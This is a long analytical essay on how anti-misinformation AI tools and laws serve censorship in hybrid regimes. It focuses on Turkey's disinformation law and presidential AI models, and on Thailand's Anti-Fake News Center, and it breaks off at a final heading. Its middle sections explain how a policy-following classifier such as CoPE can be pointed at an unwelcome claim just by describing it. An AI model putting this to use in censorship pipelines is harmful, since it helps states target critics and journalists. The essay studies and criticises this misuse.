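# Anti-misinformation AI tools as instruments of censorship in hybrid regimes

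## Hybrid regimes and the tools sold to fight disinformation

Anti-misinformation tools are software that collects public posts, picks out those that look false or harmful, and passes them to people who can correct or remove them or punish their authors. Newsrooms, social media platforms, election observers and governments use these tools. Many governments have also set up agencies and passed laws to fight misinformation. *Probing the paradox*, Dragomir's 2025 study of state media and censorship, reports that the Center for International Media Assistance counted 105 laws against false information that governments adopted between 2011 and 2022, 91 of them from 2016 onwards.

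The tools carry a particular risk in hybrid regimes, where elections are real but unfair and the government puts pressure on courts, newspapers and opposition parties. There, the office that decides what is false often answers to the politicians the public is arguing about. Turkey, for example, runs its centre for countering disinformation from the presidency.

### Three ways of drawing the line

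The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) classifies countries as hybrid regimes based on their democracy scores. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) scores 167 countries and territories out of ten, based on electoral process, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. According to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* (2026), full democracies score above eight, flawed democracies between six and eight, hybrid regimes between four and six, and authoritarian regimes below four.

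The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which gathers judgements from thousands of scholars and country experts, classifies countries as closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies or liberal democracies. It has no hybrid category, and the nearest is the electoral autocracy. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a country that holds multiparty elections for the executive but has too little freedom of expression and association, or elections that are not free and fair enough. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. Electoral autocracy is the most common type, and 46 percent of the world's people lived in one in 2025.

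Freedom House, an American nonprofit, gives each country up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, then labels it Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The table lists the latest scores from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* and V-Dem's regime types for five countries where governments have used laws or tools against false information.

| Country | V-Dem type, 2025 | Political rights (of 40) | Civil liberties (of 60) | Freedom House status |
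|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Electoral autocracy | 16 | 16 | Not Free |
| Thailand | Electoral autocracy | 11 | 22 | Not Free |
| Bangladesh | Closed autocracy | 15 | 29 | Partly Free |
| Pakistan | Electoral autocracy | 12 | 20 | Partly Free |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 31 | 31 | Partly Free |

The raters disagree most about Thailand. EIU's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025) scored it 6.27 and classed it as a flawed democracy, while neither V-Dem nor Freedom House calls it a democracy of any kind. Its scores in four of the index's five areas average about 5.75, which is in the hybrid band, but its 8.33 for political participation raised the overall score above that band. A company that screened government customers by regime label would therefore accept or refuse Thailand depending on which rater it used.

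Freedom House gives Turkey and Pakistan the same total score, 32, but labels Turkey Not Free and Pakistan Partly Free. It converts each country's political rights and civil liberties scores into ratings from 1 (most free) to 7, and the average of the two ratings decides the label. According to Democracy Web's *About Freedom in the World*, an average of 3.0 to 5.0 is Partly Free and 5.5 to 7.0 is Not Free. Turkey scores higher than Pakistan on political rights, so its worse label must come from civil liberties, where its 16 points must fall in a lower band than Pakistan's 20. EIU ranks the two the other way round. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey neared authoritarianism as democratic decline continued in 2024* reported that EIU's 2024 edition gave Turkey 4.26, making it a hybrid regime three places above the authoritarian group. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn noted that Pakistan got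 2.84 and the authoritarian label. EIU cut Pakistan's score by another 0.41 points in 2025, to an all-time low.

V-Dem downgraded Bangladesh to a closed autocracy in its 2025 data, presumably because an interim government had run the country since a mass uprising ousted Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in August 2024. But Freedom House scores it well above Turkey, Thailand and Pakistan. The interim government announced parliamentary elections for early 2026, so V-Dem's label may already be out of date.

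India is the most contested case. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026 Methodology Questions* (2026) requires an electoral democracy to score at least 20 points for political rights, 30 for civil liberties and 7 for its electoral process. India meets the political rights and civil liberties thresholds, the latter by a single point, while the other four countries miss both. V-Dem classifies India as an autocracy, outside the "grey zone" it uses for countries whose margin of error straddles a border between categories. *Assembly Elections 2026* (2026), from the Indian magazine Open, called this description one-sided and questioned sorting countries into watertight categories. The objection to the categories has some merit, since V-Dem's own steering committee endorses the institute's main democracy scores but not the four-type classification based on them. The scores themselves are harder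 to dismiss, because EIU, which uses a different method, lowered India's score by 0.33 points in 2025, one of the largest falls worldwide that year.

### Falsehood, intent and the official version

Misinformation is false information, whatever the motive of the person who spreads it. Someone who forwards a bogus cure to relatives in good faith spreads misinformation. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads in order to deceive. Policy writers often add mal-information, which is true information that someone publishes to cause harm, and CIMA's count of laws covers all three. A prosecutor in a misinformation case has to show that a claim is false, and in a disinformation case that the speaker also meant to deceive. In a mal-information case, the claim can be accurate.

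Governments have good reasons to want this work done. Foreign states run influence operations, and Denmark responded in 2019 by making it a crime to spread disinformation that helps a foreign state sway Danish opinion. Dragomir found no tangible evidence that the provisions have harmed press freedom. Untrue claims about vaccines and treatments did real damage during the Covid-19 pandemic. A rumour about a kidnapping can bring out a mob within hours, long before a court could sit. Fraudsters can now imitate a voice or a face cheaply, and arguments for free expression are unlikely to persuade a bank customer who has lost her savings to a cloned voice. Organised manipulation is also real, and officials do a good deal of it themselves. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2023* (2023) found at least 47 governments using commentators to steer online discussion in their favour.

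A court can test fraud and incitement, though, without ruling on the truth of a political claim, because somebody lost money or called for violence. Problems arise when the offence is falsehood itself. To decide that a claim is false, an official compares it with a record, and the government keeps the record on the subjects where the public most needs reporting (deaths in custody, a disputed vote count, who won a road contract). The ministry's denial then serves as proof, and a reporter who contradicts the ministry has published a falsehood by definition. Requiring proof of intent offers limited protection, because prosecutors can infer bad intent from a history of criticism. An independent court or a well-funded newspaper can counter the official record with other evidence, but in a hybrid regime both are under pressure.

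Official accounts are sometimes wrong. Dragomir describes a documentary in which a public radio journalist celebrated a Romanian general for leading a battalion through a battle in Iraq in 2004. The battle had taken place a year earlier, between American marines and Iraqi forces, and the general had no part in it. By the time the story was discredited, he had become defence minister and then prime minister, and the journalist had become an adviser in his ministry. If Romania had then had an office for correcting false claims about the armed forces, it would have used the documentary as a reference.

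### From a post to a person

Vendors sell anti-disinformation software under many names, but the work follows a fairly standard sequence, from collecting posts to acting on them.

Collection means gathering public posts through a platform's data interface, by copying web pages, or from citizens' tips. The system stores each post with its author, its time and the posts it repeats or answers. Marketing firms were collecting posts by keyword, topic, account or sentiment well before language models existed, and they call the practice social listening. AI extends collection to speech, video, text inside images and languages the operator cannot read.

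A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, then picks out the posts that need checking. It learns from example posts that people have labeled, for instance as "true" or "false".

The software then converts each flagged post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists, and groups the posts whose lists are similar. A language model can summarise each group in one line, so an official sees forty narratives instead of two hundred thousand posts. Sorting and summarising the posts used to take a room full of analysts.

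Account mapping draws a network in which two accounts are connected if they repost each other or share the same link within seconds. A tight cluster may indicate a troll farm, or a student movement that has agreed on a slogan and an hour to post it. The graph looks much the same in both cases, and the mapping also ranks the most connected accounts, which in a student movement are the organisers.

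Identification attaches a name and address to an account. Software can help by matching a face or linking a pseudonymous account to a named one, but telephone registration, internet providers' logs and platforms' customer records are more dependable. To get these records, the state needs either legal power or a company willing to hand them over without it. Lawmakers can also make identification easier. In *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet* (Hendrix, 2026), Kian Vesteinsson of Freedom House explained that Turkey's parliament had passed a ban on social media for under-15s that requires people to prove their age solely through a government-run digital identity system. In effect, the system ties every account to a real name.

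Officials can then correct the material, remove it or prosecute those responsible. A language model can draft a correction in seconds. To remove material, officials need a platform that complies with a takedown order (an official demand to delete or block content) or equipment that lets the state block the material in the network. To prosecute, they need a statute, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge, and AI has so far done little to make any of these unnecessary.

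The savings therefore come mostly in the early steps, where labour used to limit how many people a government could watch. A police force that can read only a thousand posts a day has to choose its suspects before it starts, but it can wait until afterwards if it can read everything. Freedom House similarly objects that social media monitoring drops the standard of probable cause and treats everyone as a possible wrongdoer.

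In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced six AI systems through ten stages, from the first idea to current use. The systems included number-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, and predictive systems in Israel, China and Russia. They expected the features that enable repression to differ sharply between regimes, but found the same features in democracies and autocracies, in different mixtures: administrative data that police could repurpose, rules too weak to deter misuse, and human reviewers who did not really review. None of the six is an anti-disinformation tool, and all were chosen because they had plenty of public documentation in English, so the comparison is weak evidence of how common these faults are. It does suggest that requiring human review offers little protection by itself.

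### What a flag is worth

A few ratios measure a classifier's quality, and vendors have a strong incentive to quote the most flattering one. Precision is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly. Recall is the share of items that should have been flagged that the classifier did flag. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is low if either is low.

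Suppose an agency screens a million posts, of which 10,000 contain a false claim. Its classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. That makes 9,000 correct flags and 49,500 wrong ones, so precision is 9,000 ÷ 58,500, or about 15 percent. The vendor can still truthfully advertise 90 percent recall. The harm from the wrong flags depends on what happens next. If a careful person reads each flagged post, the agency wastes a lot of staff time. If a platform deletes flagged posts automatically, it wrongly removes 49,500 of them.

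Precision measures the share of posts flagged by a tool that were also labeled as disinformation in the test data. A precision of 95 percent is informative when independent fact-checkers supplied the labels, but when a ministry supplied them, it shows only that the ministry had labeled 95 percent of the flagged posts as disinformation.

### Classifiers that follow a written policy

Until recently, the classification step slowed censors down, because a conventional classifier recognizes only the categories it was trained on. To target something new, a censor had to collect and label new examples and train the model again. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that doesn't need this retraining. The model, whose name is short for Content Policy Evaluator, comes from the San Francisco company Zentropi, and the paper has co-authors at Stanford. It reads a written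 policy and a post, and returns a single digit indicating whether the post falls under the policy. The operator can change what it looks for by editing the policy.

The team trained the model on contradictory labels. For each of seven subjects, such as hate speech, harassment and drug sales, they wrote policies that ranged from very permissive to very strict, and for some subjects they made further versions by removing a definition or a protected group. The same post therefore appears in the training data many times with opposite labels, depending on the policy beside it. A model that relied on a general sense of what hate speech looks like would keep getting the answer wrong, so it has to read the policy. Each policy had to be clear, but whether it was wise made no difference to the training. To test for clarity, the team had a language model reword each policy, labelled the same posts under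 both wordings, looked at the posts where the labels differed, and revised the text until the F1 score between the two sets of labels rose above 0.9.

On hate speech, CoPE reached 89 percent precision and 93 percent recall. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model since replaced by much stronger ones, reached 97 percent precision and 78 percent recall. CoPE did worse on harassment, where its precision was 69 percent, so nearly a third of its flags were wrong. All the tests were in English. CoPE has nine billion parameters, which Zentropi estimates is about 1 percent of the size of the largest models, and runs on a single graphics card. The company released it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement.

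The team deliberately left out policies that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, because a reader cannot settle either from the text alone. CoPE therefore does not detect falsehoods, but this is not much of an obstacle to a censor. An official who has already decided that a claim is false can write it into the policy, for example by instructing the model to flag any post asserting that someone altered the vote count in a certain province. The model then only has to judge whether the post makes that claim, which such models do well, and not whether the claim is true. The CoPE experiments included no policy of this kind, and Zentropi had not validated the model in any language but English, so it is unclear how well it would work in Turkish or Bengali. Still, there is no obvious barrier to using the approach this way.

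Chakrabarti and colleagues openly acknowledge that authoritarian governments already filter content with machine learning, citing the Russian regulator Roskomnadzor, and that a faster and more accurate model could make such systems work better. They propose a licence that would forbid mass surveillance and let the licensor restrict the model if a user breaks the terms. They concede that enforcement is difficult and expect the licence to help mainly in places that respect the rule of law. This undermines most of their case, because a licence constrains a ministry only if somebody can sue the ministry and win, and by then the weights are on the ministry's own computers.

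Keeping CoPE private would probably not have changed much. The CoPE paper's survey of rival systems includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and IBM's Granite Guardian, which are also open-weight and can take a policy as an instruction. Such tools also have benefits. A small forum that cannot afford a moderation team can use them to enforce its own rules. If the operator publishes its policy, people can read and dispute it, which they cannot do with the internals of an ordinary classifier.

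### How common the laws are

A classifier that flags unwelcome posts becomes an instrument of censorship when a law requires someone to act on its output. The best-known count of such laws dates from 2023, when Freedom House reviewed 70 countries and found that at least 22 had legal frameworks requiring or encouraging platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social and religious speech. The PDF edition gives 22; the web version, which the CoPE paper quotes, gives 21. Because the count covers legal frameworks, a country could be included without any documented automated removals. Older methods were more widespread at the time, with 41 governments blocking websites and people in 55 countries facing legal consequences for what they had said online.

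Dragomir asked which kinds of government pass laws against disinformation. He took CIMA's list of 78 countries with such measures and matched 75 of them to his State Media Monitor, which grades government control over public and state broadcasters. He also added democracy, press freedom and corruption indices. More than 90 percent of the countries had state media wholly or partly under government control. Over 43 percent were authoritarian in EIU's classification. Seven were full democracies: Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, Denmark, France, Greece and Taiwan.

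His data do not fully support his conclusion that authoritarian governments and flawed democracies mostly use these laws as instruments of censorship. Dawn reported that EIU counted 60 authoritarian states in its 2024 edition, or 36 percent of the 167 it covers, so the 43 percent share among countries with these laws is only modestly higher. State control of the media is also the norm worldwide. Of the 601 outlets in the State Media Monitor, 84 percent lack editorial autonomy, so a high share would be expected among countries with these laws even if the two were unrelated. The study does not compare press freedom before and after a law, and it treats a law that prosecutors use every week the same as one they have never used. It does establish that these laws are not unique to dictatorships. Slightly under half of the countries that have them are hybrid regimes or flawed democracies, where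 courts and elections still have some influence and where the way officials apply a law can make the most difference.

Nord and colleagues found that government censorship of the media had worsened substantially in 44 countries over the decade to 2025, a larger number than for any other indicator they track. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) recorded a sixteenth consecutive year of decline in internet freedom. Its sample of 38 countries was smaller, so the result cannot be compared directly with the 2023 count. It also found that lawmakers had mostly written narrow rules on AI-generated content, to prevent impersonation and harassment and to protect children, but that officials in some countries had used such rules to curtail legitimate speech.

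Bangladesh made the largest gains in that edition. It went a full year without an internet shutdown for the first time since 2016. But Hendrix writes that the interim authorities sometimes used the old government's methods against people who supported, or seemed to support, Hasina's party.

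## Turkey: a presidential disinformation centre and its AI models

The Directorate of Communications handles press relations for the Turkish presidency and presents the government's views to the public. One of its units, the Center for Countering Disinformation (DMM in Turkish), collects claims that circulate on social media and publishes bulletins declaring them false. The Directorate also builds AI models and uses them on submissions to CİMER, the presidency's channel for citizens' requests and complaints. The Center cannot arrest or prosecute anyone, but since October 2022 prosecutors have been able to bring disinformation charges under Article 217/A of the penal code, which its critics call the disinformation law.

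### Article 217/A

Under the article, a person who publicly spreads false information can go to prison for one to three years. Söylemez stresses in *Disinformation law*, an analysis for the court-monitoring site Expression Interrupted, that the information must also concern the country's internal or external security, public order or public health. The person must have spread it "purely with the intent" of causing anxiety, fear or panic, and in a way likely to disturb the public peace.

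Read literally, this offence is narrow. The word "purely" should exclude nearly all journalism, because a reporter who wants to inform readers, or even to embarrass a minister, has some motive besides causing panic. Feti Yıldız, deputy chairman of the government-allied Nationalist Movement Party, repeatedly assured parliament during the debate that the law would not target journalists.

The other conditions are looser. A prosecutor only has to show that the public peace was likely to suffer, and almost any political subject touches public order. The wording also does not specify who decides that a claim is false, or on what evidence. Kerem Altıparmak, a legal scholar who has defended journalists under the article, told Söylemez that cases are usually flawed before a court reaches these questions, because prosecutors often fail to specify which part of a report is misleading. Without knowing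 which statement is at issue, a defendant cannot prove it true.

Altıparmak also said that some investigators effectively treat the Center's denials as evidence. He objected that the Center is not a judicial authority and that a public body's denial cannot by itself support a criminal accusation. This is the most direct connection anyone has described between the Center and the prosecutions, but it rests on one informed lawyer's account, and he cited no case that a bulletin had decided.

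### The cases of 2026

Turkish police can hold a suspect briefly, after which a magistrate may jail them until trial. English-language reports usually call the first step detention and the second arrest, and some counts combine the two.

The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a New York-based press freedom group, documented 16 arrests and detentions of 14 journalists under the disinformation law between the start of 2026 and 4 September, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey uses disinformation law to silence journalists, CPJ says* (2026). By 12 October, CPJ's Turkey representative, Özgür Öğret, put the number of journalists at 22 or more.

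The Istanbul news site Bianet has a broader count that includes charges such as insulting the president and terrorist propaganda. It recorded 13 detentions of journalists in the first quarter, and its *Government steps up censorship and imprisonment of journalists* (2026) added seven arrests between July and September. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey arrested at least 6 journalists in second quarter of 2026* reported that courts sentenced six journalists that quarter to a combined seven and a half years and suspended three of the sentences. Bianet's *Journalists speaking out means prison and persecution!* reported that three of the six, Barış Pehlivan, Murat Ağırel and Zafer Arapkirli, were convicted of spreading misleading information.

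These totals cannot be added together, and even single cases are hard to classify. Alican Uludağ, a court reporter for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, went to jail in February. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s media crackdown deepens with 13 journalist detentions in Q1, report finds* attributed this to Article 217/A. Söylemez writes that prosecutors accused Uludağ under it, but the formal ground for jailing him was insulting the president. A joint statement that CPJ (2026) published with other press groups in April supports Söylemez's account.

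An April study by Veriler Ne Diyor, a Turkish data journalism platform, found that at least 83 journalists had faced the accusation 114 times since the law took effect. Prosecutors dropped 41 of the 54 investigations it documented without bringing charges. Most of the journalists in those files were therefore investigated over work that prosecutors could not, or chose not to, take to court, though the high rate of dropped cases might also suggest that prosecutors filter out weak complaints.

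Individual cases show how broadly Turkish authorities interpret "false information". A court jailed Mehmet Yetim, who edits a local broadcaster in Şanlıurfa, over an error in a report about violence at a school, even though he had corrected it, according to CPJ's *Journalist Mehmet Yetim arrested in Turkey for 'spreading disinformation'* (2026). İrem Delice went to jail in August after her local outlet reported the death of a woman named Gülşen Erdoğan under the headline "Erdoğan passed away", as CPJ's *Journalist İrem Delice arrested in Turkey on suspicion of 'spreading disinformation'* (2026) describes. The headline was clickbait, but it was literally true. Ali Tarakçı predicted on X that an unnamed cabinet minister would resign. None did, and a court jailed him in September, although a prediction is not false when someone makes it. The authorities also blocked his entire X account in Turkey.

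Some investment funds failed to meet withdrawal requests in mid-September, and the securities regulator ordered the liquidation of 131 funds with 455,758 investors. In October, courts jailed two journalists and put two more under house arrest over their coverage of the funds, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s crackdown on journalists nears ‘crisis point,’ CPJ says* (2026). One of the four was Ağırel, whom a court had convicted that spring. Another, Mustafa Balcı of the newspaper Sözcü, had shared a photograph of the ruling party's spokesman at a concert, sitting one row in front of Osman Arıkan Nacar, a suspect in the fund investigation. CPJ could not establish which of Balcı's posts or articles had led to his arrest.

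### İsmail Arı's two cases

İsmail Arı, who covers corruption for the left-wing daily BirGün, had faced the accusation six times by April 2026, more than any other journalist. He spent 104 days of that year in jail in two separate cases.

The first began on the evening of 21 March, when police detained him in the northern province of Tokat, where he was on a holiday visit, and drove him about 450 kilometres to Ankara. The investigation had started with a video in which he discussed public money going to foundations linked to President Erdoğan's family. It grew to include a report on a dormitory project at a school Erdoğan had attended, a comment on political influence over the appointment of judges, and a post alleging irregularities of 630 million lira at the Yunus Emre Foundation, a public body.

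Arı told police that the state should have given him a medal for the last of these stories. He said that after his report, the government's foundations directorate had filed a criminal complaint, the police financial crimes unit had carried out an operation, and prosecutors had drawn up two indictments. If his account is right, some officials acted on the story while others listed it as possible disinformation.

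Arı's trial opened on 5 June, after 75 days in detention. Prosecutors sought up to eight years in prison for spreading misleading information and breaching confidentiality, in an indictment that Arı said was 58 lines long. His lawyers unsuccessfully asked the court to refer Article 217/A to the Constitutional Court. Samanyolu Haber's *Gazeteci İsmail Arı ilk duruşmada tahliye edildi* (2026) reported that the judges released him and adjourned the trial to 9 October.

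The second case began with a complaint from Ebubekir Şahin, who used to head the broadcasting regulator RTÜK and now runs the telephone company Türk Telekom. Arı had reported that Şahin gave relatives management jobs at the regulator. On 20 October Arı went to the Ankara police, who had phoned to ask for a statement, and they detained him. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish court jails journalist after complaint by former broadcasting regulator chief* (2026) reported that a magistrate jailed him the next day. According to Arı, the stated reason was that he might flee.

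Bianet's *Ebubekir Şahin şikayet etti, hapis tutulan İsmail Arı’ya dava açıldı* (2026) reported that the indictment concerned two posts and carried a sentence of up to five years and four months. In one post, Arı had published the WhatsApp messages in which he asked Şahin for comment. The other reproduced Şahin's own account of attending the opening of a school conference hall, in which he warmly thanked the Nacar family for paying for it. Arı reposted this with a newspaper report after Nacar had become a suspect in the fund affair, according to Anka Haber's *Gazeteci İsmail Arı hakkında beraat ve tahliye kararı verildi* (2026).

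Prosecutors argued that Arı had distorted the apparent truth and meant to spread fear and panic. At the hearing in Ankara on 19 November, he asked how anyone could distort a man's words by posting a screenshot of them. He also pointed out that the final page of the indictment accused him of damaging the honour of the suspect, who was Arı himself. This description of the indictment comes from Arı, as his own newspaper reported it, but the prosecution did little to contradict him. Agos' *Gazeteci İsmail Arı hakkında tahliye ve beraat kararı* (2026) reported that the prosecutor at the hearing asked for his acquittal and release, and that the court acquitted him on both charges.

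Arı had by then spent 29 days in jail over a screenshot. He said after his arrest in October that he would not have had to serve time for the offence even if convicted. If so, his pretrial detention was a heavier punishment than the sentence would have been.

### The government's defence

The government says that the law does not target journalists or legitimate reporting, and that it is needed to counter false information, especially online. In a May 2022 speech, before parliament passed the law, Erdoğan described "digital fascism" as a threat to people's access to accurate information.

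Concern about disinformation is reasonable. After the earthquakes of February 2023, a false report about a collapsing dam could have sent thousands of people onto the roads that rescuers needed. In the fund crisis, a rumour that a healthy fund was about to fail could have made it fail. Supporters can also argue that the system corrects itself, since prosecutors drop most investigations. Sinan Aygül, the first journalist convicted under the article, received a ten-month sentence over posts about alleged child abuse, but a court later overturned the conviction and acquitted him in 2024.

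However, Aygül's posts dated from December 2022, so the correction took more than a year, and he had spent time in jail. The Center can publish a rebuttal on the day a rumour appears, which is far more effective at stopping a panic than a trial months later. The known October cases also fit the stated purpose badly, because the journalists were in trouble for discussing possible ties between the fund affair and people in the ruling party. Trade Minister Ömer Bolat, the subject of one broadcast, filed a criminal complaint against two of them. CPJ asked the Justice Ministry about the September arrests and received no reply.

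### The Directorate's own models

The fullest public description of the Directorate of Communications' AI is a list by its head, Burhanettin Duran, in *Head of Communications Duran’s statement on our Directorate’s artificial intelligence initiatives*. The Directorate runs language models and vision-language models, which also take images, on its own servers with graphics processors. The models are "air-gapped", meaning cut off from outside networks. Staff have a closed chatbot called CibGPT, programmers have a coding agent called İlgen, and a system called ULAK lets employees query old databases in ordinary language.

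Two items on the list are closer to the Center's work. Duran said that AI had improved the Directorate's monitoring of international media and its analysis of risks, crises and the news agenda, and that AI classifies submissions to CİMER. Neither amounts to scanning Turkish citizens' posts. The monitoring he described covers foreign media, and sorting letters by subject, so that a pension complaint reaches the pensions office, is ordinary clerical work. But CİMER could also receive tip-offs about what other people have written, and the same software could forward those to the police. Duran did not list the software's categories, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has one for such tip-offs.

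He did not name the models either. He called them "domestic" and said that the Directorate had fine-tuned them, which means training an existing model further on its own material. A Turkish developer could have trained that existing model from scratch, or Turkish engineers could have adapted a foreign open-weight model. Many organisations would call either one domestic. The base model's origin affects its licence and the biases it inherited, but it matters much less for the Directorate's independence, because no supplier can withdraw the weights or see what they do once they are on an isolated server.

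Isolating the models has the innocent purpose of keeping citizens' letters off a foreign company's computers. But without a network connection the models cannot read X, so any monitoring system has to run separately or rely on someone copying posts to them. Duran did not say how the models and the monitoring system connect.

### What a classifier learns from official labels

The Directorate of Communications published the Center's bulletins as a dataset of about 2,810 records, its first upload to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and data. Each record pairs a false claim from social media with the official response, in Turkish and English, on subjects including earthquakes, elections, migration and the economy. The Directorate wrote that it wanted to help developers build models that detect disinformation in Turkish. The licence lets anyone reuse the records, even commercially,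 if they credit the source.

Every claim in this data is labelled false, so a developer who trains a classifier on it also needs examples that are not false. The official responses and ordinary news stories are both possible sources, but with either one the model could score well without learning to tell true claims from false ones. The official responses read like government prose and the claims read like social media, so the model could rely on the difference in style. With news stories, the model could learn to treat the Center's favourite subjects as suspicious, because the false examples mention disaster agencies and ballot boxes more often than the news does.

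The choice of claims to check matters as much as the verdicts. A government office has strong reason to rebut a false story that its disaster agency stole aid, but little reason to rebut one that the agency delivered aid to a village it never reached. False claims that favour the government therefore tend not to enter the data.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 500 are critical of the government and 500 are favourable, and 200 in each half are false. The ministry correctly labels the 200 false critical claims as false, but it also gives that label to 60 accurate critical claims, perhaps because a report embarrassed someone. It labels no favourable claim as false. A classifier that learns to copy the ministry perfectly will flag the same 260 claims, all of them critical.

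| Measure | Against the ministry's labels | Against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 260 of 260 (100%) | 200 of 260 (77%) |
| Recall | 260 of 260 (100%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Accurate critical claims flagged | None, by definition | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| False favourable claims flagged | None exist, by definition | 0 of 200 (0%) |

The developer has only the ministry's labels to test against, so they see the left column and conclude that the model is flawless. More data would not help, because the mistakes in the labels all point in one direction and the model learns to repeat them. If the mistakes were random, a large enough dataset would let the model average most of them out.

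One prosecution suggests what such a record might contain. Yüsra Batıhan, a reporter for the Mezopotamya news agency, received a suspended ten-month sentence for posts alleging that the disaster agency AFAD had obstructed journalists and seized aid after the 2023 earthquakes. If a record paired this allegation with an AFAD denial, a model trained on it and others like it would associate AFAD, aid and words such as "seized" with falsehood. It would then give a high score to the next person who made the accusation, even one with photographs, because its training data did not include them. Arı's story about the Yunus Emre Foundation would be even harder to label. By his account, the financial crimes police acted on it, but other officers questioned him over it, so the label would depend on which office recorded the story.

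Developers could also use the records without training a classifier, by matching each new post to similar claims on the list and retrieving the official answers. This suits a file of claims and rebuttals better than training a classifier does, and it works well against recycled hoaxes. But matching by wording does not distinguish posts that repeat a rumour from posts that mock it or investigations that find new evidence for it.

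The dataset still has value. A ministry is often the first to know whether a dam is intact, and independent researchers can now check the Center's verdicts in bulk, which was hard when they had to work through individual bulletins. They could have fact-checkers outside government relabel a sample and publish the rate of disagreement, and they could add false claims that officials have made. The greater danger is that developers who do neither might build a large Turkish training set that keeps only the text and the word "false" from each record, dropping the fact that the presidency supplied the verdict. The Directorate itself hardly needs the dataset for censorship, because an official can now get a policy-following classifier like CoPE to flag an unwelcome claim by describing it, without any labelled examples.

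### From monitoring to arrest

No public evidence shows that the Directorate's models or dataset led to any of these arrests. When press groups identify what triggered a case, they usually point to a person. Şahin complained about Arı, and the trade minister complained about Ağırel and his colleague İsmail Saymaz. The journalists publish under their own names and often appear on television, so finding them did not require software.

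The number of cases also gives little reason to suspect automation. The 114 accusations that Veriler Ne Diyor found span about 41 months, fewer than three a month, and a few officials reading the opposition press could easily produce that many. The harshest measures of the autumn needed even less technology. Police raided the opposition broadcaster Halk TV in October and the authorities took control of it, then did the same to Sözcü TV on 17 November, according to CPJ's *Turkey / Europe & Central Asia*.

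Two details in the files are compatible with automated searching but do not prove it. Investigators questioned Uludağ about 13 posts he published between January and October 2025, and the March case against Arı grew from one video to four items. Somebody had gone back through months of their work, which a program could do in seconds but an officer with a web browser could also do in an afternoon.

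The only specific allegation about AI concerns facial recognition. Police detained Hazar Dost of the investigative platform Ortak on 6 July, ostensibly because he had failed to testify in a 2018 case. He was released the next day and said that officers had physically abused him. In a joint statement that month, CPJ (2026) and other groups mentioned suspicions that facial recognition had played a part. If it did, it would have helped police find a man they already wanted, not evaluate his writing.

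There is no comparable lead for police software that picks out social media posts. That could reflect secrecy, since Altıparmak complains that even defendants often do not learn what they are supposed to have got wrong. The journalists' cases may also be the wrong place to look. The Stockholm Center for Freedom reported that Turkey's journalists' union has found prosecutors increasingly using Article 217/A against trade unionists, environmental activists, opposition youth groups and retirees protesting about poverty. Officials do not know most of these people's names in advance, so an automated search would be far more useful against them than against a famous reporter. If such screening has led to arrests, the evidence is most likely in their case files, which few journalists or lawyers read.

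## Thailand: automated screening at the Anti-Fake News Center

Thailand's Anti-Fake News Center regularly publishes how many posts it screens, flags and sends for checking, while Turkey's Directorate of Communications publishes no such figures. The Center belongs to the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, which also enforces the Computer Crime Act, Thailand's main law on online speech. V-Dem classes Thailand as an electoral autocracy.

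The Center opened on 1 November 2019 under Prime Minister Prayut Chan-o-cha, the general who led the 2014 coup. He had headed a junta for five years and remained prime minister after elections that March. The plan for the Center dated from the junta. Amnesty International's *They Are Always Watching* (2020) reports that a reform assembly endorsed in July 2017 the creation of centers to monitor social media for "inappropriate" content.

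A month before the Center opened, the digital minister, Buddhipongse Punnakanta, promised that it would have nothing to do with legal action or arrests, according to Bangkok Post's *Govt's anti-fake news centre to open next month*. But when it opened, Bangkok Post's *centre goes live to fight fake news* (2019) reported that the Center would forward anything that appeared to break the law to the police, whose new cyber task force would work alongside it.

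### What the software does

At the launch, Buddhipongse said that AI and human staff would look at the 10 to 20 most-shared items on the big platforms. Two state telecom companies, TOT and CAT Telecom, which the government merged in 2021, supplied the technology and some of the staff. In *Anti-Fake News Policy Implementation*, a master's study at Chulalongkorn University based on interviews with officials and police, Malainoy (2022) found that the ministry had set up no new department and had hired TOT to run the systems and data under the supervision of ministry officials. The budget for 2020 to 2027 was 668 million baht, roughly 20 million dollars.

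A later minister, Chaiwut Thanakamanusorn, said the AI searched Facebook, X, Instagram and TikTok, gathered text, images and video, monitored posts automatically and identified their sources, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand mobilises 400 agencies to combat fake news and scams*. "Sources" could mean websites, accounts or people, which matters to anyone posting under a pseudonym.

The Center currently asks the agency concerned whether a claim is true. A claim about a cure goes to a department of the health ministry, and a claim about troops goes to the army. The agency replies that the item is true, fake or distorted, and says whether it wants the Center to publish the answer, so an agency that has to confirm an embarrassing story can keep the confirmation off the Center's website. Officials do not say that the AI decides what is true. Thairath's *DE Ministry Reports Over 864 Million Fake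 News Alerts* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the ministry's permanent secretary still described AI that would help verify news as a plan for the future.

Malainoy also describes an exception for claims about named people in the government policy and security category. The Center's director and deputy director judge these claims together with the police units that investigate online crime, so the police help decide whether a claim is false before anyone asks whether it is a crime.

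### From a flag to a police file

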